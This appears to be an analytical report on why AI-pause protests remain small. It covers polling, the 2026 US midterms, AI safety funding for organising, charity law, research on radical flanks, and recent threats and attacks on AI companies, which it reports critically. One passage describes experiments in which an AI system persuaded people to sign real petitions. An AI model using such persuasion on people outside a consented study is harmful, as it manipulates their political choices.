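Even so, two teams using different methods in different countries both found that the main argument for a pause was the least effective one they tried. This supports a narrow version of the demand explanation, in which few people will act on the fear of extinction, but it does not show that few will act on AI for other reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children first and connect these to wider safety rules later, though they admit the second step might never happen. If it doesn't, the result could be a bigger movement that does not want a pause.

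More than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial, about 870 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is nearly as many as the highest estimate for PauseAI's march in November 2026, but signing takes little effort, and these people were already taking part in a study. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, six times the number of people who marched in London in February. That ratio exaggerates the difference in demand, because marching takes more commitment than signing. Still, opposition to data centres is clearly intense in some places, and Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans did not want one near them.

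Worrying people and mobilising them may also require different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked to an AI system about causes such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations increased the share who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. They paid participants, so a campaign would struggle to get the same attention.

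Jobs may be an example of this gap. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An organiser could try to change those views, so low willingness to act today does not prove that organising would fail.

Seismic also identified people who might be easier to recruit. It estimates that its five countries contain 20.2 million "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI heavily, fear for their own jobs and go to protests much more often than other people. If one in a thousand of them joined a march about AI, 20,000 people would attend. Seismic extrapolated this estimate from a survey, and these people may want job protection rather than a pause, but the size of the group suggests that organisers have people they could ask.

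### Did AI matter in the 2026 midterms?

Voting takes less effort than marching, so people who care moderately about AI might vote on the issue before they would march about it. In Britain, Diffusion found that supporters of AI regulation were more likely to vote than its opponents. Age could explain this, if older people are both keener on regulation and more likely to vote. The finding also does not show that anyone chose a candidate because of AI.

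The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a bigger test. Less than three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, was struggling in its campaign to discourage AI regulation. Hashim thought this was mainly because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation. Candidates seemed to agree. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and Leading the Future itself spent money supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

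A Senate nominee in a large state would be unlikely to propose a ban on superintelligence if he expected it to lose him many votes. But such a proposal doesn't show that a ban wins votes, because politicians often adopt positions that most people only mildly like. Some candidates may also have had donors in mind, since AI safety groups were spending heavily on the elections.

The individual races are hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional district, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the result was hardly a rejection of regulation. The Democrats' national victory is no clearer, since the party that does not hold the White House usually gains seats in midterms. Reuters reported in November that investors feared the victory would slow the construction of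 data centres, but their fears do not show that voters elected the new Congress to act on AI. Exit polls that asked people which issue decided their vote would be much stronger evidence.

### Could people be hiding their worry?

Low salience and small crowds might both understate public concern if people keep quiet about fears they think are unusual. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so they dismiss someone who mentions the danger from AI as if it were shameful to believe in it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. If that is right, worried people who speak timidly, or not at all, give one another the impression that the worry is odd.

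This could reduce turnout in two ways. People might conceal their worry, or they might discount it, reasoning that everyone else would look more alarmed if AI were really dangerous. Those who discount their worry would honestly tell a pollster that they were only somewhat concerned.

Few people can be hiding a general worry about AI. In Verasight's survey, 85% said they were concerned about losing human oversight, so at most 15% could be hiding that concern. It is more plausible that people hide a fear of extinction, which sounds stranger, or how strongly they feel.

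Pollsters can use a list experiment to detect views that people hide when asked directly. They show a random half of respondents four unremarkable statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am afraid that AI will kill my family". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agreed with, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages were 1.7 and 2.0, that share would be 30%. If only 20% admitted to the same fear when asked directly, then about one person in ten was hiding it.

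Discounting is harder to detect, because the respondent has nothing to hide. A researcher could ask people how worried they are and how worried they think others are, then tell a random half how worried others actually are and see whether that half is more likely to attend a protest. The information might lead some people to attend because they feel less foolish, while others might stay home because, as Olson's free-rider argument predicts, they decide that enough people are worried that they aren't needed.

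## How much have AI safety funders spent on mass organising?

PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend about $640,000 a year. AI safety work of all kinds received perhaps $800 million in 2025, so the two groups' share was less than 0.1%. Including newer and smaller organising groups would raise the share, but they would have to spend ten times as much as these two combined to bring it close to 1%.

### Which groups do mass organising?

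"Advocacy" includes both lobbyists who brief congressional staff and organisers who train volunteers, but only the organisers are likely to bring people to a march. The table therefore sorts AI safety spending by the activity it funds.

| Type of spending | What the money buys | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Work on making AI systems safe and controllable | Redwood Research, university laboratories |
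| Policy research and lobbying | Reports, draft laws and meetings with officials | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Mass communications | Advertising, videos, journalism and message testing | Seismic Foundation, Tarbell fellowships for journalists |
| Elections | Support for candidates, or attacks on them | Public First, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
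| Mass organising | Recruiting, training and coordinating members of the public | PauseAI, PauseAI US, Pull the Plug |

Some organisations belong in several rows. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, both lobbies and gives grants to other groups. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, helped to start the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The coalition's 50 or more member organisations coordinate policy work and develop campaign messages, which is lobbying and mass communications rather than mass organising.

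The organising groups also do some insider work. PauseAI US, which has 15 or more local groups, has had more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. PauseAI UK helped to arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. The $640,000 figure counts these groups' whole budgets as organising money, so it is a generous estimate.

### What the organising groups spend

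PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and the middle of 2026, according to Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That is an average of less than $200,000 a year for a federation with groups in more than 15 countries. Da Rui and Fournes both work for PauseAI and were appealing for donations, so they had a reason to stress how little money it had.

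For most of that time PauseAI had hardly any paid staff. It paid two contractors, who helped run its first training conference in June 2025. It appointed a professional executive team and hired several country organisers only after its leadership changed that December. The team had a chief executive and directors of organising and communications. Fournes, the chief executive, had previously worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay.

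The average therefore understates what PauseAI was spending by 2026. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that just keeping the executive team and running two conferences costs $300,000 a year. If PauseAI was already spending that much, PauseAI and PauseAI US together were spending about $740,000 a year.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 (roughly $130,000) a year. Adding this to the total would count it twice, because PauseAI paid all of the British group's costs until 2026 and its $600,000 already includes them. PauseAI US raises its own money. It has three staff and a budget of about $440,000 a year, more than twice PauseAI's average of $200,000, and it set out to raise $1 million for 2026 to hire more people. Adding PauseAI's average to PauseAI US's current budget gives the figure of $640,000 a year.

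Budgets leave out unpaid work, which is the main resource of most protest groups. PauseAI UK has about 20 volunteers who each spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked. At three hours each, the 20 behind-the-scenes volunteers provide 60 hours a month, a little over a third of one full-time job. Even if they work twice as long, they do less than one full-time employee would. They may still contribute more to a march than an employee, because each has friends to invite.

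Humans in Control (2026) is a newer American organising group that wants AI safeguards to be a serious issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow became executive director in August. Warnow co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped to organise the People's Climate March, so he has far more experience of large protests than most AI campaigners. His paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams. This is mass organising in the strict sense, though the group's early work consists more of presentations and local teams than of protests.

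Pull the Plug has a team of five, including a campaigner who plans its national demonstration and a fundraiser who seeks money from members, foundations and individual donors. Its main demand is for binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Its spending counts as money for bringing people to marches about AI, but not as money for demanding a pause.

Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of organisations in the field, that grassroots groups have received far too little funding compared with the rest of AI safety. Most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates used to run one of these groups, and so is hardly neutral but has seen the effects of a small budget firsthand. Gates says that organisations short of money develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they could have been ambitious.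 If this is right, underfunding limits the number of organisers and also leads the remaining ones to plan smaller events, which reduces turnout further.

PauseAI's leaders also think that a lack of money, not a lack of public interest, holds them back. Da Rui and Fournes report that about 200 people apply to volunteer every month, and that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in. This is good evidence of some unused demand, but not of a lot. Across 15 countries, 200 applicants a month is about 13 per country, few enough for one organiser in each country to phone them all within a working week.

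### Who pays for organising

The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have given money to PauseAI US. Most of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. PauseAI has depended on a few gifts. A volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, funded its conference in Brussels in February 2026. Its leaders want to hire a fundraising director so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". In June 2026, it had enough money to last until October.

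Some funders have supported the organisers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US disputes that her group struggles to raise money. She considers its finances healthy for its age and its range of donors wider than that of most comparable charities, although she has also complained bitterly about being rejected by Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field. The groups have also asked for modest sums. PauseAI's most ambitious plan would cost $3.5 million a year, less than 0.5% of the $800 million, and would pay for five regional organisers, a content team, lobbying staff in several countries and its first paid advertising.

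Money for organising can also come from small donations, which matters for the investment explanation. Political movements often rely on them, and a cause that the public cared about strongly could pay for its own organisers. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and can employ its own staff. If one in ten of the 20,000 or more people who signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September 2026 gave $10 a month, the campaign would raise at least $240,000 a year, more than PauseAI's average annual spending up to then.

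A small budget is partly a sign of low demand, because if few supporters are willing to give, organisers will have little money whatever foundations do. But collecting small donations takes staff, mailing lists and payment systems, which a group with two contractors does not have. An early grant could have paid for these until donations could cover them.

### What AI safety funders pay for instead

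Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours is a career advice charity that gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from the same funder. The grant presumably covers several years, but it is at least 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

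This comparison is a little unfair because Redwood employs expensive AI researchers, while a protest group mostly needs people who will work for less. Smaller grants offer a fairer comparison. By the middle of 2025, Open Philanthropy had listed a grant of $1,610,178 for the general costs of SeedAI, an American AI policy group, which is more than two and a half times PauseAI's total spending since 2023. Another $500,000 went to a leadership training programme at Speculative Technologies, a non-profit research organisation.

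Other funders also made large sums available for research, policy and training:

| Spending | Amount | Years of PauseAI and PauseAI US at $640,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, funds raised by September 2026 to train people for AI safety work | $50 million | 78 |
| Redwood Research, one grant | $36 million | 56 |
| SFF, all AI grants in 2025 | about $29 million | 46 |
| Astralis Foundation, one call for policy proposals in 2026 | about $10 million | 16 |
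| SeedAI, one grant | $1.6 million | 2.5 |

The Astralis money is for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) states that most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. A $2 million grant for one project on middle powers would be enough to run PauseAI US for four and a half years.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide award AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 60 people direct only $200 million, each is responsible for an average of $3.3 million, or five times the combined budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US. In early 2026, there were probably more AI safety grantmakers than paid staff at these two groups. PauseAI US has three staff, and PauseAI has an executive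 team of about the same size plus several country organisers.

### How small is the organising share?

SFF is the easiest funder to compare against because its grants are public. In 2025 it allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations. About $29 million of this went to AI, or between $28 million and $31 million depending on how one classifies organisations that do several kinds of work. Some of the rest went to preventing pandemics, and smaller amounts went to other subjects, including fertility and forecasting. PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend $640,000, equal to 2.2% of the $29 million.

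That percentage is a comparison of sizes, not a share of SFF's money, because the two groups also have other donors. SFF is also much smaller than the field as a whole. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that AI safety receives between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with $800 million as a best guess. The estimate is rough, partly because many grants are never made public, but Hazell's "hundreds of millions" is compatible with it. The share for PauseAI and PauseAI US is then

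$0.64 million ÷ $800 million = 0.08%,

or eight cents in every hundred dollars. With the lowest total, $400 million, it is 0.16%. With the highest, it is 0.03%.

The numerator is uncertain too, since it leaves out Humans in Control, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and others. But only a very large omission would change the conclusion. If the missing groups together spent ten times as much as PauseAI and PauseAI US, total spending on organising would be about $7 million a year, which is still under 1% of $800 million and under 2% of $400 million.

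A low share of funding does not by itself mean that organisers have too little money. Marches don't need computer chips or laboratories, so a small budget may be enough. The share can also change when spending on organising does not, because much AI safety money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of those companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving, are heavily exposed as well. If a crash in AI stocks cut total funding from $800 million to $160 million and left organisers' budgets unchanged, their share would rise fivefold.

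The total has probably grown. Hazell expected it to pass $1 billion a year soon, and in September 2026 Stan wrote that a further $40 billion a year depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public. Unless the organisers' budgets also grow, even a small fraction of that increase would make their share negligible.

The absolute amount is more useful than the share for testing the investment explanation. At $100,000 per organiser, including pay, travel and a share of office costs, $640,000 would support six or seven people. PauseAI and PauseAI US have also had to spend this money on management, websites, lobbying and conferences. A movement with this budget could have personally contacted only a tiny fraction of the millions of people who tell pollsters they are worried.

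### What changes if election money counts?

Much more AI safety money went into the 2026 American elections. In mid-October Hashim and Irwin reported that Tomorrow Together, a new political fund concerned with AI safety, had announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates supported by the anti-regulation fund Leading the Future, and had just announced $1.65 million in new donations. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had given another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws who was running for Congress.

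The three amounts spent or given add up to $8.2 million, 13 times the combined annual budgets of PauseAI and PauseAI US. Public First's gift to help one candidate would have paid for both groups for more than four years. The full amount must be higher, because the $3 million came on top of earlier gifts and the campaign had more than two weeks left. Hashim thought the safety side was willing to outspend Leading the Future, which had spent $28.4 million by then.

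The next table shows how much the answer depends on what counts as organising. It also adds election money to the $800 million total, because that estimate predates the campaign.

| What counts | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | $0.64 million | 0.08% |
| The same, plus $8.2 million of election money | $8.8 million | 1.1% |
| The same, plus election money equal to Leading the Future's $28.4 million | $29 million | 3.5% |
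| PauseAI and PauseAI US, direct lobbying and $8.2 million of election money | about $29 million | 3.6% |

The last row's figure for direct lobbying, $20 million a year, comes from the same former employee of the Center for AI Policy, who thought lobbying's true share of AI safety money could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Advertising would raise the share further, by about one percentage point for every $8 million spent.

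The figure for funders' attempts to reach the public can therefore be about 45 times as high as the figure for protest groups alone. The higher figure is the wrong one for explaining small protests, because a television advertisement against a candidate is meant to get viewers to vote and doesn't create a local group. In the turnout formula, it may raise the share of people who sympathise, but it does little to raise the share who are asked to march.

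By the autumn of 2026 some AI safety donors were spending freely on elections, which weakens one version of the investment explanation, that these donors dislike every kind of public politics. But they were not all the same people as the foundations' grantmakers. Hashim noted that the donors included employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and individuals can give to political funds in ways that charities cannot.

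### Does American law stop charities from organising?

American tax law restricts what many funders can support. Donations to 501(c)(3) charities are tax-deductible, but these charities may not take part in election campaigns and may do only limited lobbying. Under an optional spending test, a charity may use up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year for lobbying, and only a quarter of that allowance for urging the public to lobby. A charity with PauseAI US's budget of $440,000 could spend up to $88,000 on lobbying, including at most $22,000 on asking citizens to contact their representatives about a bill.

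Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without such limits, but their donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations, employers' donation schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts people use to give to charity) cannot easily support them. Private foundations also face a heavy tax if they earmark a grant for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

These rules help explain why lobbying and election groups struggle to get foundation money, but they explain much less about organising, which foundations could legally have funded. A charity can recruit and train volunteers and hold public meetings, and a rally for a pause in general does not normally count as lobbying if it isn't tied to a specific legislative proposal. Humans in Control, for example, has a charity that pays for volunteer recruitment, training, local chapters and community presentations,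 and a separate arm that handles work with candidates.

Lobbying groups, like organisers, could struggle to raise money. The Center for AI Policy worked entirely as an insider group. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, organised eight briefings and drafted a licensing law for advanced AI. SFF backed it more than once, but it shut down in 2025 because it could not raise enough to continue. A former employee partly blamed funders for demanding more of advocacy groups than of research groups, but also admitted that the organisation had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. People familiar with the funders thought these mistakes were the main reason for the shortfall.

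One closure with several causes is weak evidence about funders in general, but staffing across the field supports the same conclusion. The Center for AI Policy's director estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the former employee thought five was more realistic. More than ten fellowships trained people for research, and none trained them directly for advocacy. Funders' spending on the insider strategy went mostly to research, and organisers were competing for the rest with lobbyists who were also short of money.

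## Why did funders prefer insider work, and is the fear of backlash justified?

Funders chose insider work partly because it had produced results and partly because they thought a public campaign could backfire. Research on other movements supports that fear when protesters use violence and, less strongly, when they use disruptive tactics such as blocking roads. It gives little reason to expect a backlash against peaceful marches, which make up most of what pause campaigners do.

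Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published its reasons for rejecting PauseAI US. The best clues come from one of its founders, who wrote about how to discuss AI with the public, and from outsiders who argued against a mass movement or studied the field's donors.

### What funders hoped to gain from insider work

By 2024 the insiders had a good record. Transformer credits them with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute that tests new AI models, and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the AI companies had also won a lot of computing power for their work. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law, but the funders had settled on their strategy long before then.

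Influence over AI companies depended on good relations with them. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a field in which the people building advanced AI and the people trying to prevent its harms belong to the same social circles. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Defenders of the grant argue that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, and that the grant may have given the funder more say over safety. A funder with that access could lose it by also paying for protests outside the company's offices.

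But access and protest can work together. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner. He threatened companies such as Revlon with hostile advertisements and demonstrations, which gave him bargaining power that he used in regular conversations with their employees.

Early AI safety researchers also treated the danger mainly as a technical problem, and protesters can contribute little to technical research. Donors in the field like to see evidence that a grant will work. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely act without "absolute concrete proof". Organisers can't offer such proof, but neither can most of the researchers these donors support, because nobody can measure how much a project has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

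Holden Karnofsky has come closest to giving a funder's own explanation. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped to run it until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In January 2023, a few months before PauseAI existed, he wrote in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that shouting slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could "do more harm than good", if only by making important ideas annoying.

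Karnofsky's larger worry was that people would absorb only half of a warning about AI. Suppose a campaigner tells a defence official that AI will be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so the official may conclude that his country must build AI before anyone else does. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen several times.

He still wanted people to spread the message, and he disagreed that raising awareness had so far done more harm than good. But he wanted listeners to understand the risks well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. People cannot learn that much from a march, so anyone who applied his standard would see little value in funding one.

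The fear of starting a race has some historical support. Transformer reports that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But the readers who reacted this way were technologists and investors, so the episode is at least as much a reason to worry about persuading powerful insiders as about persuading the public.

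Some people also doubt that public opinion can affect the outcome. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that many developers want to race, so little would change if the safety-minded ones withdrew. This is a good objection to asking cautious companies to stop voluntarily, but a weaker one to a law that binds every company, which politicians are more likely to pass if voters want it. PauseAI's leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support.

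### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, makes the fullest public case against a mass movement. It urges funders to dissociate themselves from efforts to build one. Its three main arguments concern changing demands, fake support and guilt by association.

Leicht argued that useful AI policy changes as quickly as the technology, but a movement cannot easily change its demands. Campaigners who had called for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand, because companies passed that level long ago. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Campaigners cannot measure progress against extinction risk this way, so members might treat any new demand as a betrayal.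 Leicht expected more popular grievances, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take over.

The broad demands of the December 2026 march in London show that some of this has happened. But Leicht also claimed that AI safety has no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, which united very different British voters. A pause is such a goal, though it may be the wrong policy. An illustrator and a computer scientist can both support it, and a new model from OpenAI doesn't make it obsolete.

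Leicht's argument about fake support concerns astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. In 2025 Congress considered a ban on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht believes they did so because public opposition, voiced by figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, seemed genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it. The vote is also good evidence that public opinion has some influence on AI policy.

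Opponents do accuse campaigners of astroturfing. Garry's List (2026), a website hostile to AI safety campaigners, attributes opposition to data centres in one American state to five years of work by an outside network, though it accepts that residents have legitimate concerns about water and energy. Such accusations may not persuade politicians. Medicare became law even though the AFL-CIO's campaign for it was not spontaneous.

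Finally, Leicht expected the public to judge the whole field by its most visible protesters, because most people know nothing else about it. Shared donors would make it easy to link the protesters to the rest of the field. He described the push for a movement as "well-funded", which is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's spending of less than $600,000 in three years.

Even Leicht supports some organised public pressure. He recommends groups that represent a particular constituency, such as artists, workers or young people, and praises Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. His argument could explain why a funder would reject PauseAI, but not why funders spent so little on organising of any kind.

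### Was Open Philanthropy protecting Anthropic?

Holly Elmore says that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a campaign. She now believes it was serving Anthropic's interests.

There are reasons to suspect that conflicts of interest contributed to funders' preference for insider work. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Campos and Schiff think such ties may make it harder for the field's main organisations to fund anything that AI leaders would see as too hostile, and they call the potential for conflicts of interest "real". Open Philanthropy had also given millions of dollars to animal welfare groups that ran public pressure campaigns against food companies, so it had no general objection to activism.

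None of this establishes a motive. Karnofsky published his objections to simple slogans before Elmore had a protest group that donors could fund. A sincere belief that AI campaigns are unusually likely to backfire would also explain why Open Philanthropy treated them differently from campaigns for hens. And a financial interest in Anthropic doesn't always stop a donor from supporting protesters. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, was an early investor in the company, yet SFF has funded PauseAI US.

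People who reject Elmore's charge say that she and the funders simply disagree about what works. The two sides differ on how the public would react to a pause campaign, how much good safety researchers can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. These are hard questions, and reasonable people could disagree about them without trying to protect an AI company.

Elmore thinks people who assume that AI safety requires good relations with the AI companies will tend to reject a pause because it would threaten those relations. If she is right, bias is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, because a funder could sincerely believe an estimate that its social ties had influenced. Internal records of how Open Philanthropy assessed her proposal would be better evidence than either side's account.

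Elmore also says that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, refused to come to her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause. Many AI safety donors and staff belong to this movement. If funders reasoned the same way, low investment would have helped keep crowds small, which would in turn have discouraged investment.

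### How disruption affects moderate groups

People who fear guilt by association are predicting a negative radical flank effect, in which radicals discredit the whole movement. The effect can also be positive, when radicals strengthen moderates, for example by making them look reasonable or by creating a crisis that moderates can help to settle. The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984).

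Haines tested this by collecting figures on outside donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that donations to moderate groups grew as other activists became more militant, and concluded that militancy had helped moderates more than it hurt them. The country also grew richer and its laws changed during those years, so his findings can't rule out other causes, but they are some evidence against the assumption that radicals frighten donors away from moderates.

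Experiments can isolate the effect better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change. In each, participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical aims. The moderate group looked more reasonable by contrast, and participants identified with it more.

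Two of the same researchers had reported a seemingly opposite result. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) describes six experiments on protests for causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. The dilemma is that these tactics attract attention and put pressure on institutions but reduce popular support for the movement.

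The findings are compatible because the experiments measured support for different things. If activists block the road to an OpenAI office, drivers will think worse of them, and perhaps of their cause, according to the 2020 experiments. According to the 2022 experiments, the drivers may also think better of a separate group that holds a lawful rally. Both sets of experiments measured what people said soon after reading a description, so neither shows how long the reaction would last or whether anyone would act on it.

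A study of a real protest found a similar pattern. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) used surveys of about 1,400 British people from before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

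The gain was small, and the study had no comparison group of people the protest had not reached. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt began the same week, and news about it could also have raised support for Friends of the Earth. The study came from Social Change Lab, which is sympathetic to protest, but it used nationally representative polling and its result agrees with the experiments.

Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, gave Transformer another example, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but the lab credits it with greatly raising the issue's profile, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

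None of these studies tested protests about AI, where radical and moderate groups may be harder to tell apart. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, and he doubts that it would in AI safety. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and journalists still cover them together, even though Stop AI's founders left PauseAI because Elmore expelled them for wanting to break the law. Climate campaigners can point to decades of separate work by Friends of the Earth, but most people don't know what PauseAI is.

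Research institutes and lobbyists are easier than PauseAI to distinguish from a group that blocks roads, so the negative effect is a bigger danger for peaceful protesters than for the insider organisations that Leicht wanted to protect. Opponents could weaken that distinction by publicising shared funding, but a donor could reduce the risk by supporting only groups that forbid lawbreaking.

Most disruptive protest about AI so far has come from groups that aren't demanding a pause. In July 2026 Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a future Microsoft data centre (Wilkins, *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*, 2026). In November protesters broke into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam (International Business Times, *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction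 Site*, 2026). The main exception is Stop AI, which opposes superintelligence and whose founders favoured civil disobedience.

### Threats and violence since 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. The co-founder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but it alerted security staff at the large AI companies and warned publicly that he might be dangerous. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence. The co-founder was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

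On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Within two days they also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and police released them pending investigation.

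The 20-year-old had used the public chat servers of both protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him over one ambiguous message. It also says that he attended no events and had no role in the organisation. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

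Garry's List, however, says he held "six community roles" within PauseAI. This may refer to labels on his account on Discord, the chat service PauseAI uses, which calls such labels "roles". Having one would not make someone an organiser. Still, the claim shows how easily opponents can turn a weak connection into a damaging one, as Leicht predicted.

In September 2026, attackers ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). According to Darth Sahara (2026, *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний и оставили призыв «Сожгите дата-центры»*), the attack took place in Montreal and damaged two offices, one belonging to the Quebec research institute Mila.

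Critics blame the campaigners' language. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed the protest groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, since a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone could see violence as self-defence. But that language did not start with protesters. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that in 2015 he himself called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

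Companies may do similar damage by presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that this message can make people desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can fuel resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. He also warned against confusing groups that want a pause with those that want to destroy technology.

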